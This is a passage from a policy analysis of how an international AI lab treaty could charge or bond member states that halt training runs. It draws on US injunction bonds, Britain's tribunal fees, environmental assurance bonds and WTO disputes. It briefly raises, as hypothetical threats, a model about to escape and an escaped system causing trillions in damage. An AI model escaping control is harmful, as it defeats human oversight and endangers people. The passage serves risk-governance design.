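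The association didn't win until 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down the federal law behind the restraining order. The association then claimed the bond, but the trial judge refused because the order had been correct under the law as it stood in 2014. The Third Circuit disagreed, two to one. It held that a party has been wrongfully enjoined if it "had a right all along" to do what the order prohibited, even if the judge was right to issue the order at the time. The leagues' good faith didn't excuse them either. The dissenting judge pointed out that every court to consider the actual ground for the order had agreed with it.

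Under the same hindsight test, a member that halted a run on the best evidence available at the time could owe money because of an evaluation method invented two years later.

### Why the bond is usually the limit

In *Russell v. Farley*, decided in the 1880s, the Supreme Court held that a court that had issued an injunction without a bond had no power to award damages for it, apart from adjusting who paid the legal costs. The Court repeated in *W.R. Grace v. Rubber Workers* (1983) that a party harmed by a mistaken injunction "has no action for damages in the absence of a bond". The bond therefore creates the claim as well as securing it, and a successful defendant can normally recover its proven losses only up to the amount of the bond.

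A bond can be much smaller than the loss. The racing association eventually sought more than $150 million, according to Skadden's *District of New Jersey Throws Out $150 Million Damages Claim From Sports Leagues* (2018), an account by the leagues' own lawyers. The bond was $3.4 million, about 2% of that, and it covered only the first 28 days of a ban that lasted for years. The association argued that the leagues' bad faith entitled it to more than the bond, but the appeals court did not decide that question.

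Another group of defendants tried the same argument in 2026. *Court Awards Full TRO Bond to Wrongfully Enjoined Defendants* (Donoghue, 2026) describes a cosmetics company that obtained a restraining order against a group of Amazon sellers and later dropped its case. The judge awarded the sellers the entire $10,000 bond but nothing more, because they hadn't shown that the company acted in bad faith.

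The facts of *W.R. Grace* show how a treaty can depart from the American rule. The company had made conflicting promises about layoffs to its union and to a federal anti-discrimination agency. It followed a court ruling for the agency, but an appeals court later reversed that ruling. An arbitrator ordered the company to compensate the workers it had laid off, and the Supreme Court upheld the award. No bond covered those workers, but they recovered because the union contract gave them a right to the money.

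A lab treaty is also an agreement, so it can create a debt without a bond, or one much larger than the bond. A clause that only requires P to post $8.1 million leaves open whether P could owe more, so the drafter needs to specify this. The earlier analysis supports limiting P's loss to the bond when an honest halt fails, and allowing a larger debt only if reviewers find bad faith.

### From $4 billion to nothing

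In 2006 the drug company Apotex began selling a generic version of the blood thinner Plavix while Sanofi, which sold the original, was suing it over the patent. A judge stopped further sales. Crouch reports that Apotex asked for a $4 billion bond and that the judge set it at $400 million after considering evidence of lost profits, lost market share and the cost of relaunching the product.

On appeal, Apotex complained that the $400 million bond was only a tenth of the drug's annual market, but a company selling at generic prices could hardly have expected to earn the value of the whole market. Sanofi replied that the bond was far more than Apotex could lose, since the judge hadn't recalled the pills Apotex had already shipped. The appeals court left the amount unchanged because trial judges have wide discretion over it. The majority of a lab's members would have the same reason as Apotex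 to ask for too much, which is another argument for a tariff that the members agree on before anyone knows who will halt the lab.

The trial judge in *Otsuka America Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Hetero Labs Limited* (Federal Circuit, 2026) required no bond from Otsuka when he barred Hetero in July 2025 from launching a generic version of Otsuka's neurological drug Nuedexta. He thought Hetero's financial risk was "speculative at best" and worried that a multi-million-dollar bond would have "a chilling effect on access to justice".

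On July 1, 2026, the Federal Circuit upheld the injunction by two votes to one but unanimously rejected the zero bond. It had to follow the law of the appeals court that covers Delaware, and that court had never excused a bond when an injunction stopped a business from making money. By then the patent had only six weeks left, and the judges told the trial court it could consider this when setting a new amount. If Hetero won, it might well have no claim for the year it had spent off the market.

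The ruling gives little support for requiring a bond from a poor state that halts a lab. The Delaware rule has exceptions for cases where the defendant faces no financial loss, for non-commercial cases where a bond would cause hardship, and for lawsuits that enforce important federal rights or public interests. A safety halt is closer to a public-interest case than a drug company's patent claim is, although it also stops commercial work. Crouch adds that appeals courts elsewhere in the country let trial judges set the bond at zero.

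The Federal Circuit responded to the worry about expense by noting that, under Delaware's local court rules, a winning party can recover the reasonable premium on a required bond from the loser as part of its legal costs. A lab treaty could adopt the same rule, so that the lab repays a member's bank fees whenever reviewers uphold the member's halt. This would remove much of the unfairness of a non-refundable fee, although the member would still have to pay it upfront.

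### Proving the loss

A bond doesn't pay out automatically. The legal blog Chicago IP Litigation describes a February 2026 ruling in a patent case brought by the company Bright Head. Bright Head had obtained a restraining order, backed by a $10,000 bond, that froze the Amazon accounts of several online sellers. The judge later denied a preliminary injunction, and one of the sellers claimed the bond.

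The judge agreed with the seller that the restraint was wrongful, holding that refusing the injunction and ending the restraining order settled the question even though no court had decided the patent claim. Bright Head had asked Amazon to lift the freeze, but that didn't help its case, because a bond is meant to compensate the defendant, not to punish the plaintiff.

The seller still received nothing, because it hadn't proved the amount of its loss. Its accountant multiplied average revenue of $1,597.58 a day by the 110 days of the freeze, for about $176,000, then subtracted costs to reach a loss of $94,058.78. But the costs were listed in generic categories based on vague references to internal records, and nobody explained some of the figures in the screenshots. The judge therefore refused to award even $10,000 and gave the seller two weeks to produce better evidence.

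Without a tariff, a lab would face the same task of proving its losses, but on a much larger scale. Courts don't expect an exact figure, but the Third Circuit requires proof that the order caused the loss and that the amount isn't speculative. A lab that kept poor records could win the review and still collect very little, even from a fully funded bond.

### How large a bond to require

Rule 65(c) ties security to the defendant's probable loss, which would be $900 million for a 30-day halt of the example lab. The charge that gives P the right incentive is only $8.1 million. The difference matters even if P never has to pay, because posting security costs money. If a bank's fee is 2% a year and the review takes six months, a $900 million guarantee would cost P $9 million, which is more than the charge. An $8.1 million guarantee would cost $81,000.

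The bond can also grow with the length of the halt, as it did in the betting case. For P, the aligned charge is $270,000 for each day that the whole lab is idle, or about $119,000 if the lab finds other work for 70% of its chips on the terms described earlier. A three-day halt to examine a suspicious test result would need at most $810,000 of security. P would then have a reason to end the halt as soon as it had an answer, and it wouldn't have to raise a month's security up front.

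An American judge can make the applicant arrange security first, but a member that suspects a model is about to escape can't wait that long. The halt should therefore take effect on a written undertaking, which the member would have perhaps five working days to replace with firmer security. If it missed that deadline, the halt would lapse unless the reviewers extended it. The undertaking would also have to cover those first days, or a member could order a series of short halts without securing any of them.

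A bond this small would not deter the government in the earlier example that halts the lab on a pretext. Deterring it required a charge above $222 million under strict liability and $500 million under a bad-faith rule. If every member had to post that much in advance, sincere members would bear the expense of a rule aimed at members that act on a pretext. It is better to keep the advance bond small and collect any bad-faith charge afterwards by other means.

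### Cash, guarantees, promises and deductions

A halting state could secure its debt in four main ways. The table assumes that the treaty sets up each one before any dispute arises.

| Form of security | How soon a halt can begin | Chance of collecting | Effect on a state with little credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposited on joining | Immediately | High, if a neutral institution holds it | Ties up scarce money for years |
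| Bank guarantee | Immediately if already in place, otherwise after days or weeks | High, while the bank is solvent | High fees, and the bank may want cash as collateral |
| Undertaking | Immediately | Depends on the state's willingness to pay | Costs nothing in advance |
| Deduction from dividends or computing | Immediately | High, up to the value of the member's share | Costs nothing in advance, but the state may later lose computing it needs |

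Cash is the simplest to collect, but it costs a poor state more than a rich one. Perrings, in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research in Activities Involving Uncertain Future Effects*, gives the yearly cost of a deposit as

*W* × (*r* − *d*)

where *W* is the sum deposited, *r* is the market rate of interest and *d* is the rate the deposit earns. Suppose deposits earn 4%, R borrows at 4.5% and P borrows at 10%. A $900 million deposit would cost R $4.5 million a year and P $54 million, or 0.27% of P's GDP. An $8.1 million deposit would cost P $486,000 a year, which is affordable but still about half of what P would pay as its budget share of a month-long halt.

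A bank guarantee avoids tying up the whole sum only if the bank trusts the state to repay it. Otherwise the bank asks for collateral, and the state must deposit cash and pay a fee as well. Existing loan agreements may also restrict the state from pledging its assets to a new creditor. The guarantee should require the bank to pay when it receives the reviewers' certificate that the halt failed, because a bank that can examine the dispute could delay payment for years.

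Deduction doesn't require a bank. If members receive computing in proportion to what they pay, P's 0.1% share of the example lab's computing costs $30,000 a day to provide, or about $11 million a year. The lab could recover $8.1 million by withholding that share for about nine months. It could keep P's dividends instead, but a lab may go years without a profit, and even if it distributed $5 billion a year, P would be due only $5 million.

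The same method can't enforce a large debt against a small member. Recovering $900 million from P's computing share would take more than eighty years. If R paid half the budget, its share would cover the same debt in 60 days, but R might be harder to cut off. In Forethought's design, the United States would host half the data centers, and a government with the machines on its own territory may keep using them.

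For an ordinary failed halt, P's computing share is therefore adequate security, and requiring cash as well would achieve little. The treaty would need to stop P from escaping the debt by leaving the lab, for instance by letting the lab keep a departing member's share until the review is over. It should also exempt the computing that P's own experts use for safety checks, because losing it after a mistaken warning would make P less able to identify real dangers later.

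### When a government refuses to pay

A state may not pay even after a clear legal judgment against it. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 after mines in the Corfu Channel damaged two British warships and killed sailors. Albania refused, even though the Allies had kept Albanian gold in London since the Second World War and Albania wanted it back. The two governments settled only in 1992, when Albania agreed to pay $2 million and Britain agreed to the gold's release.

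State immunity makes it harder to collect through national courts, which generally can't try a foreign state for its public acts or seize property it uses for public purposes. A state that agrees to let a court hear a case hasn't also agreed to let it seize assets, so a payment clause needs a separate, express waiver for enforcement. Even then, creditors may struggle to find assets they can seize, because the law gives special protection to embassy accounts, military property and central-bank reserves.

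The 2004 United Nations convention on state immunity allows enforcement against property that a state has set aside to satisfy the claim. A deposit that the treaty dedicates to failed halts should fit this exception. Few states have ratified the convention, but courts often use it as a guide to customary law. A guarantee avoids the immunity problem because the other members would claim against a bank rather than a state, provided that the halting state doesn't own the bank. Deduction also avoids it because the lab already holds what it would deduct.

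Whoever holds a deposit must also be able to resist pressure. If P's money sat in a bank in R, R could freeze it during an unrelated dispute. An institution such as the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, would be a more neutral choice, with instructions to release the money only when the reviewers direct it to.

The members could also penalize nonpayment by suspending a debtor's votes. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country that falls two years behind on its contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless circumstances beyond its control prevented it from paying. But suspending the debtor's power to halt the lab would be a mistake, since a government that owes money can still be right about a danger.

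The richest member is probably the hardest to collect from. Rule 65(c) exempts the United States government from giving security, presumably because everyone expects it to be able to pay. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley argued that courts were wrongly failing to require bonds from those who win injunctions against the government. An exemption like the government's at a lab would favor R, which can certainly pay but may not be willing to. If only small members had to post security, R could halt the lab on an unenforceable promise. A fairer rule would apply deduction to every member and require cash or a guarantee from any state that had already failed to pay.

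### Making the members who continue post the bond

After a member raised a serious concern, the treaty could instead let the lab go on training only if the members who wanted to continue put up security against the harm. Environmental economists have studied this arrangement most closely. In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (1990), Costanza and Perrings argued that conventional regulation of suspected environmental damage leads to legal confrontation and obfuscation, and outlined a system of *assurance bonds* as an alternative.

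*An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994) describes how an environmental assurance bond works. Before starting, a company deposits enough to cover the worst damage it could do, as estimated by a regulator with advice from independent scientists. If the company later shows that the damage was smaller, it gets back the difference with part of the interest. If damage occurs, the money pays for repairs and possibly for compensation. This shifts the burden of proof from the public to the company, which has to show that its activity was harmless.

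Perrings designed a version for activities that have no past record from which to calculate probabilities. The bond covers the expected losses from the familiar parts of the activity plus the largest loss that anyone can reasonably conjecture from the unfamiliar parts. The regulator reviews the bond regularly and lowers it as research rules out the worst possibilities. This gives the company a financial reason to investigate dangers that it might prefer to ignore.

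For the example lab, the incentive could be strong. Suppose the worst conjectured harm is $90 billion and tying up money costs the majority 2% a year. Holding the bond for a month would cost $150 million, much less than the $900 million cost of a halt, so the majority would rather post the bond and carry on. If safety tests then reduced the worst case to $9 billion, the monthly cost would fall to $15 million, saving the majority $135 million a month. But the harm from a model might not appear for years. Leaving the full $90 billion in place for two years would cost the majority $3.6 billion, so it would do better to accept the halt.

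The experimental evidence for assurance bonds is thin. Cornwell and Costanza built a computer game in which volunteers ran a company for 60 simulated years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first, players paid for environmental damage after it happened. At a random point between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a bond paid in advance. In preliminary results, players earned more profit per unit of waste under the bond. But the bond always came second, so some of the improvement could be due to practice.

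Real bonds of this type mostly cover familiar work with a predictable cost. Cornwell and Costanza list American bond requirements for companies that operate underground injection wells, drill for oil and gas on public land, or use public roads for logging. James Boyd, reviewing the wider set of American financial-assurance rules, concludes that they significantly improve cost recovery and deterrence but could be better designed. Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, identify moral hazard, shortage of cash and legal restrictions as obstacles. All three could arise at a lab. For example, the majority might influence the reviewers who decide whether it gets its bond back, and small members that supported the run might be unable to fund their part of the bond.

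If a system escaped and did trillions of dollars of damage, the bond would cover only a small part of it, and the banks backing the bond might fail in the same disaster. Compensation would not help anyone who had died. An affordable bond could also make matters worse if the majority treated it as a fee for permission to continue.

Raising the bond to match the worst case would let P block almost any run by describing a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely, unless independent experts decided which conjectures to take seriously. If harm to outsiders brought the worst case to $900 billion, a month's bond would cost the majority $1.5 billion, more than a halt would. The majority would then stop even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion.

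A smaller bond can still be useful. Cornwell and Costanza trace the idea to the refundable deposit on glass bottles, which may not cover the worst harm a discarded bottle could do but is large enough to make returning it worthwhile. A lab's majority could likewise post a deposit that it recovers by completing the tests that reviewers specify. If the tests cost $40 million, a $100 million deposit would make them worth finishing even for members who thought the warning was baseless. Such a deposit would suit a disputed product launch that the lab can reverse, and it could also pay for limited damage. If the feared harm is irreversible, the run should stay stopped until the tests are complete, however much the majority is willing to post.

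## Finding out whether charges silence poorer members

The simple model used so far predicts that a poor member will stay quiet about a real danger if a failed halt could cost it too much. Nobody has charged a state for halting a shared lab, so a drafter has to test this prediction in other settings where people must pay to challenge someone more powerful. The best test comes from Britain, where the government began charging workers to sue their employers in 2013 and had to stop in 2017.

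### Britain's employment tribunal fees

Employment tribunals, which decide disputes over matters such as unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination, were free to use until July 29, 2013. A worker suing alone then had to pay £390 to take a simple claim, such as unpaid wages, to a hearing, and £1,200 for a more complex one, such as discrimination. Part of the fee was due on filing and the rest before the hearing. The government wanted to shift some of the cost from taxpayers to users, encourage settlements and discourage weak claims. The trade union UNISON challenged the fees, and Lord Reed examined their effects in his UK Supreme Court judgment, *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (Employment Cases Update, 2017).

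The number of claims fell by 66% to 70% and stayed down. Officials had expected a drop of 1% to 5% for every £100 charged, or 4% to 20% of the £390 claims and 12% to 60% of the £1,200 claims. The actual fall exceeded all of these estimates. In its own review, the government said that an improving economy might account for a fall of about 8% in single claims, and it attributed the sharp, sustained drop to the fees.

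Tribunal judges reported that small claims, such as those for unpaid wages or holiday pay, fell more than others, as did claims that sought no money, such as those over rest breaks. In the year before the fees, 34% of successful race discrimination claims won less than £3,000. By 2015/16 only 8% did, and the median award had risen from £4,831 to £13,760, probably because people with less at stake had stopped suing rather than because tribunals had become more generous.

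The government's scheme to protect poorer claimants reached far fewer of them than planned. Officials expected about 77% of claimants to have some or all of their fees waived, but the actual share was very low at first and had reached only about 29% by 2016. A worker whose household had £3,000 in savings got no relief, however low its income, so a redundancy payment could disqualify someone who had just lost her job. Officials could also waive a fee in exceptional circumstances, but they did so only 31 times in a year when workers filed 86,130 claims.

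### Why the remaining claims were no stronger

The share of successful claims was consistently lower after the fees began, and the share of unsuccessful ones was higher. If the fees had mainly deterred weak claims, the remaining claims should have succeeded more often. Lord Reed gave no percentages, so the change may have been small. But the Lord Chancellor, the minister defending the fees, accepted that there was "no basis for concluding that only stronger cases are being litigated".

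This doesn't prove that the fees made the average claim weaker. In 2014 the government also began requiring most workers to contact Acas, a free conciliation service, before suing. If employers settled the strongest claims at that stage, the claims that reached a tribunal would have been weaker on average, with or without the fees. Still, it is hard to see how a fee that filtered out weak claims could remove two-thirds of all claims without any visible improvement in the rest.

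Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Winners could normally get an order for the employer to repay their fees, but many employers ignored such orders. A government study found that even after enforcement, only 49% of successful claimants received their full award, while 16% received part of it and 35% received nothing. Suppose partial payments averaged half the award. A worker who is 95% sure of winning £300 in unpaid wages pays £390 in fees and can expect to get back about £374, including repaid fees, so she can expect to lose money by suing. A worker with only a 15% chance of winning £20,000 for discrimination pays £1,200 and can expect to get back about £1,800.

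So the fee deterred people with small claims more than people with weak ones. Member P is much like the worker with the small, strong claim, since it would receive only 1% of the benefit of a justified halt. A government that expects to gain $200 million from delay is more like the worker with the large, weak claim.

Winners were usually entitled to reclaim the fee, so it resembled a cash bond more than an ordinary court charge. This makes the British result more relevant to a lab, and more worrying. A promise to return the money was not enough when claimants had to raise it first, couldn't be sure of winning, and didn't trust the other side to pay. A lab could solve the last problem by having a neutral institution hold the bond, but P would still have to raise the money and accept the risk of losing.

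### What the government and the judges made of the fall

The Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals*, published in January 2017, concluded that the fees had broadly met their objectives. They raised £8.5 million to £9 million a year, and Acas helped just under half of the people who came to it avoid a tribunal. The UK government (2017) also pointed out that more than 92,000 people had raised workplace disputes in the previous year, the most since the fees began. But that total includes people who only used free conciliation, so it shows that workers still had complaints but is little help in judging whether they could afford to pursue them.

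The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the fees on July 26, 2017. The lower courts had wanted evidence that particular people couldn't pay, but Lord Reed inferred from the size and persistence of the fall in claims that many people must have found the fees unaffordable. He added that even an affordable fee can block access to justice if it makes suing irrational. A payment clause could deter P in the same way, because P could find $8.1 million in its budget and still decide that no sensible finance minister would risk it for 1% of the benefit.

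Lord Reed also criticized the government's original impact assessment for assuming that a tribunal claim benefits only the people involved. He said that claims settle points of law for everyone and give other employers a reason to obey the law. A drafter would repeat the government's mistake by setting P's charge as if only P gained from its warning.

Claimants stopped paying fees on the day of the ruling, according to the University of Bristol, where one of the lawyers in the case was a professor. Local Government Lawyer's *Union wins Supreme Court battle over imposition of fees in employment tribunals* reported UNISON's prediction that the government would have to refund more than £27 million. Official statistics put single claims in the last quarter of 2017 about 90% above the same quarter of 2016, though still well below the level before the fees. Claims fell when the fees began and rose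 when they ended, which is good evidence that the fees caused much of the fall. The recovery was partial, perhaps because conciliation had permanently replaced some claims.

### The American campaign for bonds

In March 2025, the US government tried to make it more expensive to challenge its policies. In a memorandum titled *Ensuring the Enforcement of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c)*, President Trump told federal agencies to ask for security whenever someone sought an injunction that would cost the government money. The security was to equal the government's potential costs and damages, which is like requiring a bond for the full $900 million at the example lab.

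The memorandum argued that activist groups were bringing meritless suits to raise money and win attention, and faced no consequences when they lost. Meanwhile, it argued, taxpayers paid for programs and staff that the government had tried to cut, and waited for policies they had voted for. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) added that injunctions could cost taxpayers millions or billions of dollars, and that frivolous cases diverted lawyers from public safety. A Fox News column argued that courts had treated the bond as mandatory for 40 years, until sympathetic judges began treating it as optional in order to help liberal activists.

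These arguments have some merit, and most would apply to a member that repeatedly halted a lab on thin evidence. But at least one prominent supporter expected bonds to stop strong cases as well as weak ones, because plaintiffs couldn't afford them. Overley (2025), in *DOJ Seeking Steep Costs To Make Challengers Think Twice*, quoted Daniel Huff, a legal adviser in Trump's first administration, who said that activists couldn't post a $100 million bond and that "all this liberal litigation would grind to a halt".

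Overley reviewed about 140 lawsuits and found nearly 20 requests for bonds. The government sought a $32 million bond from several nonprofit groups in a case about legal help for immigrants, roughly a year's funding for the programs in dispute, and $7.5 million in a case involving the broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. In a refugee case, it mentioned the nearly $4 billion that Congress had set aside and suggested that the plaintiffs would need to secure much less if the judge protected only them. A lab's majority could reasonably make a similar offer, since a narrower halt costs less, but the halting state might then leave a dangerous system running to save money.

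The plaintiffs replied that the government was trying to price them out of court, and that Rule 65(c) exists to compensate defendants, not to deter lawsuits. The cost of a bond supports their first point. *Preserving Preliminary Relief* (Robertson, 2026) quotes a 1974 estimate that a surety charges about $20 a year for every $1,000 it guarantees. At that rate, a $32 million bond would cost the plaintiffs $640,000 a year, even if they eventually won.

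The judges mostly sided with the plaintiffs. When 19 states sued over the firing of recently hired federal workers, the judge set the bond at $100 per state, or $1,900 in total. He found the government's costs too complex to calculate quickly and thought a bond covering them would be prohibitive. The judge in the refugee case required no bond, because his order only made the government spend money that Congress had already approved. Another judge set security at zero before the government had asked for it.

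### Older exceptions for public-interest cases

Judges had been making exceptions of this kind for decades. In *Powelton Civic Home Owners Association v. Department of Housing and Urban Development* (1968), residents challenged a federal housing agency, which asked for a $20 million bond. The judge refused because a bond that large would have prevented courts from reviewing this decision or any other the agency made. He didn't believe the rule was meant to create "virtually insuperable financial barriers".

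In *Temple University v. White* (1991), a hospital challenged Pennsylvania's payments for treating poor patients. The Third Circuit told judges to consider how a bond would affect the enforcement of the federal right at stake. That instruction produced the public-interest exception mentioned earlier in the Delaware patent case. A drafter could similarly ask reviewers to consider, before they set a bond, whether it would stop a member from raising a safety concern.

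Judge Posner's court took a stricter view in *Habitat Education Center v. U.S. Forest Service* (2010). An environmental group had obtained an order against logging in a national forest and objected to posting a $10,000 bond. The court upheld the bond and refused to exempt nonprofit groups. This conflicts less with the other rulings than it seems to, because $10,000 is far less than $20 million, and a group might well have to post a few thousand dollars under either approach.

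Without a clear rule, the outcome depends heavily on the judge. Overley describes a 1995 study of two groups of retirees who sued separately over benefit cuts. One group's bond was $250 and the other's was $7 million. This disparity is another reason for the treaty to fix the amount in advance, even if reviewers can waive it.

Robertson supports low bonds in suits against the government but criticizes how judges have justified them. Some judges reason that the plaintiffs will probably win, so the government will probably suffer no compensable loss and needs no bond. But plaintiffs rarely get an injunction unless they seem likely to win, so this reasoning would eliminate bonds. She would rather judges weigh the public interest on both sides, deduct anything the government saves by waiting, and ask plaintiffs for no more than their proportional share of the cost. She thinks bonds of a few thousand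 dollars or less can deter meritless requests without blocking serious ones.

Bray, by contrast, supports greater use of bonds in suits against the government, and the harm they would cover is real. A 2025 injunction over diversity programs carried a bond of zero, so when an appeals court vacated it in 2026, the government had no bond to claim for the time in between.

### The campaign by late 2026

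Posting no bond can also make a plaintiff's injunction easier to overturn. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Education v. California*, eight states had won an order that kept the government paying teacher-training grants. The Court suspended the order in April 2025, partly because the government was unlikely to get the money back, no recipient had promised to return it, and the trial judge had required no bond. A modest undertaking might likewise protect a member's halt of a lab, because the other members would have less reason to demand that the halt end immediately.

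In June 2025 the Senate considered making full bonds compulsory. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does the Senate Reconciliation Bill Contain a Threat to Judicial Independence?* reproduces the text, which would have let judges consider only the government's costs and damages when setting the amount. Bray called it a great improvement on the House's earlier version. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill, and it never became law.

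Judges were still waiving bonds in 2026. In June, Brinkema (2026), a federal judge in Virginia, blocked payments from the administration's Anti-Weaponization Fund and required no bond, because she saw no evidence that her order would harm the government. On September 2, Judge Deborah Boardman did the same in *CASA v. Trump* (2026), which concerned a new executive order limiting birthright citizenship. The government had argued that it would have to pay benefits to people it considered ineligible, but it gave no details and didn't propose an amount. Boardman also thought that a large bond could prevent courts from reviewing the executive order.

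The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 50 injunctions that had blocked a policy nationwide since January 2025, still a historically high rate. This doesn't show that bonds fail to silence people, because almost nobody had to post a large one. The campaign is therefore much better evidence about judges than about how plaintiffs behave when a bond is expensive.

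By June 2026, courts had vacated five of the first 34 injunctions in the same count. Under a strict rule, a group with that chance of failure and a $32 million bond would have faced an expected loss of about $4.7 million if it had to pay the full amount. That is probably an underestimate, since many of the cases were still going on and more injunctions could fail.

### Poorer states in international disputes

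Workers and campaign groups are only rough stand-ins for governments. The closest evidence about states comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO), where one member can complain that another's trade barriers break the rules. Filing is free, and a losing country doesn't owe the winner its costs, but a case needs specialist lawyers and can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the system's first 25 years, Bangladesh was the only least-developed country to bring a complaint, when it challenged India's duties on Bangladeshi batteries in 2004.

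Poor countries might complain less because they export less. In a 2005 study, the economist Chad Bown allowed for this by looking at countries whose exports were affected by a disputed trade barrier, whether or not they took part in the case. Countries were less likely to take part if they were poor, couldn't retaliate effectively through trade, or relied on aid from the country they would be challenging. This is probably the best available evidence that both cost and dependence keep poorer states out of disputes that affect them.

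Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons reached a partly different conclusion in the same year. They argued that weak states would avoid suing powerful ones if they feared retaliation. If these states were mainly short of lawyers and money, they would instead focus on large markets, where a win is worth more. The pattern of complaints fitted the second explanation much better. But Guzman and Simmons studied whom countries sued once they had decided to complain. A government too frightened to complain at all wouldn't appear in their data, so Bown's approach is better for studying whether fear keeps governments silent.

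Expertise matters as well as money. Marc Busch, Eric Reinhardt and Gregory Shaffer surveyed WTO members in a 2009 study and found that governments with more legal capacity were more likely to challenge certain import duties. The equivalent at a lab would be engineers who can interpret a worrying test result. If P has none, it will stay quiet even when halting is free.

The Gambia is a poor state that did speak up. In November 2019, when its economy was less than a tenth the size of P's, it brought a genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice over the treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 states, backed the case and collected voluntary contributions toward the legal costs, including $500,000 from Bangladesh. In January 2020 the Court ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya while the case continued.

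Outside money probably made the case much easier to bring, but it also let Myanmar argue that The Gambia was a proxy for the organization, which can't sue in its own name. The Court rejected that argument in 2022. A lab's majority might also call P a proxy if another government put up P's security, and it might sometimes be right.

One successful case can't show how many other governments wanted to sue and didn't. Money also isn't always the obstacle. Bangladesh sheltered most of the refugees and had a much larger economy than The Gambia, but it had not accepted the Court's power to hear disputes under the genocide treaty.

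### How far this evidence applies to a lab

The British evidence can show only so much here, because workers paid before anyone heard their case, while P could halt on an undertaking and pay only if it lost. The earlier comparison between a charge and a flat fee suggests that a charge on failure should deter fewer strong claims than the tribunal fees did. But workers gave up claims because of fees of £390 or £1,200, whereas a strict rule without a cap could cost P $900 million.

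Governments also have advisers, budgets and the ability to borrow, so they should be better than a recently dismissed worker at judging and bearing a risk. But the official who recommends a halt could lose her job if it fails, even over an $8.1 million bill that her country could easily afford, so she might be more cautious than the country's finances require.

Fear of another government's reaction could easily deter a member more than any charge would. In 1990 Yemen voted in the UN Security Council against authorizing war with Iraq. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that it was the most expensive vote he would ever cast, and the United States soon cut an aid program that press reports put at about $70 million. Aid can also reward cooperation. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rises by 59% on average while it holds a temporary seat on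 the council.

Suppose P receives $200 million a year in aid from R and believes there is a 10% chance that R will cut half of it for a year if P halts the lab. P's expected loss from the aid cut is $10 million. A 30% chance of owing an $8.1 million charge adds about $2.4 million, so abolishing the charge would remove only about a fifth of P's total expected loss. If the charge were $100 million, it would account for three-quarters of the total. Drafters have little influence over R's aid policy, but they can keep the charge small enough that it doesn't become the main reason P stays silent.

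### What the lab should record

A lab can't tell whether charges silence its poorer members by counting halts, because there will be too few of them. When Britain charged fees for employment tribunal claims, the number of claims fell by tens of thousands a year, enough for judges to infer the cause from the fall alone. Suppose a lab's poorer members would together order an average of two halts a decade if halting were free. Even if a charge deterred none of them, there would be about a 14% chance that they ordered no halts in a given decade. The disuse of challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention is hard to interpret for much the same reason.

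The lab therefore needs to record concerns that members raise but never turn into halts. Acas had similar records in Britain because most workers had to contact it before suing. About 83,000 people did so in 2014/15. The Ministry of Justice combined these records with a survey and estimated that around 8,000 had given up because they couldn't afford the fees. The estimate left out people who could have paid but thought their claim wasn't worth the fee, and people who settled for too little because they couldn't afford to sue. A lab's record should cover members in both positions. The lab should also let a member halt at once in an emergency, without reporting a concern first.

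With such a record, a difference between members would show up much sooner. Suppose that over several years richer members as a group raise 40 concerns and poorer members raise another 40, and that ten of the richer members' concerns lead to halts but only two of the poorer members' do. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in forty. It wouldn't prove that the charge was responsible, so the lab should also ask members why they didn't turn a concern into a halt. The possible answers should distinguish the charge from the difficulty of raising security, a shortage of technical staff and fear of another member's reaction.

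| What to record, by member income | Possible sign of silence | Another explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns that never became halts | Poorer members drop a larger share of theirs | The lab fixed more of the problems they raised |
| Size of the danger behind each halt | Poorer members halt only for the largest dangers | Smaller problems are easier to settle informally |
| Time between first concern and halt | Poorer members wait longer | They need outside technical advice |
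| Share of halts upheld | Poorer members' halts are upheld more often | They prepare better evidence |
| Who knew of a danger before an accident | A poorer member knew and said nothing | It thought the lab already knew |

The upheld rate is the easiest of these to misread. If a charge makes poorer members wait until they are almost certain, their halts should succeed more often than those of richer members, and the majority might take this as proof that the charge was improving those members' decisions. A low upheld rate wouldn't show that poorer members were halting too freely, because in the British figures success rates fell while the fees were keeping out people with good claims. The lab should compare the rate with the number and seriousness of the concerns that members dropped.

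The majority shouldn't keep these records. If R could see every doubt that P had raised, P might stop raising them. The reviewing body's staff could take concerns in confidence and publish only totals for groups of members. Even totals can identify a government when there are only a few poor members, so the staff might have to combine several years of data before publishing.

The members also need a baseline. Britain could measure the fall only because it had years of statistics from before the fees. If the lab charged for failed halts from its first day, the members would never learn how often the poorer ones would otherwise have raised concerns. The treaty could delay the charge for the first two years, or apply it only to halts called in bad faith during that time, while the reviewing body recorded every concern.

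## Lowering the charge for poorer members without making halts free

If a lab's records show that poorer members are dropping serious concerns, the lab can charge them less. But this also makes needless halts cheaper for them, and the other members won't tolerate many of those when each costs $30 million a day. Governments and courts have several ways to charge people according to what they can afford, or to discourage weak claims without taking much money, but a determined member could exploit any of them.

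### Scaling the charge to income

The United Nations divides its budget among its members broadly by capacity to pay. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) gives the method for 2025 to 2027. It starts with each country's gross national income, averaged over three and six years, and makes an allowance for debt. If a country's income per head is below the world average, the method then reduces its assessed income by 80% of the percentage gap, so a country 50% below the average gets a 40% reduction. Every country pays between 0.001% and 22% of the budget, and those on the UN's list of least developed countries pay at most 0.01%.

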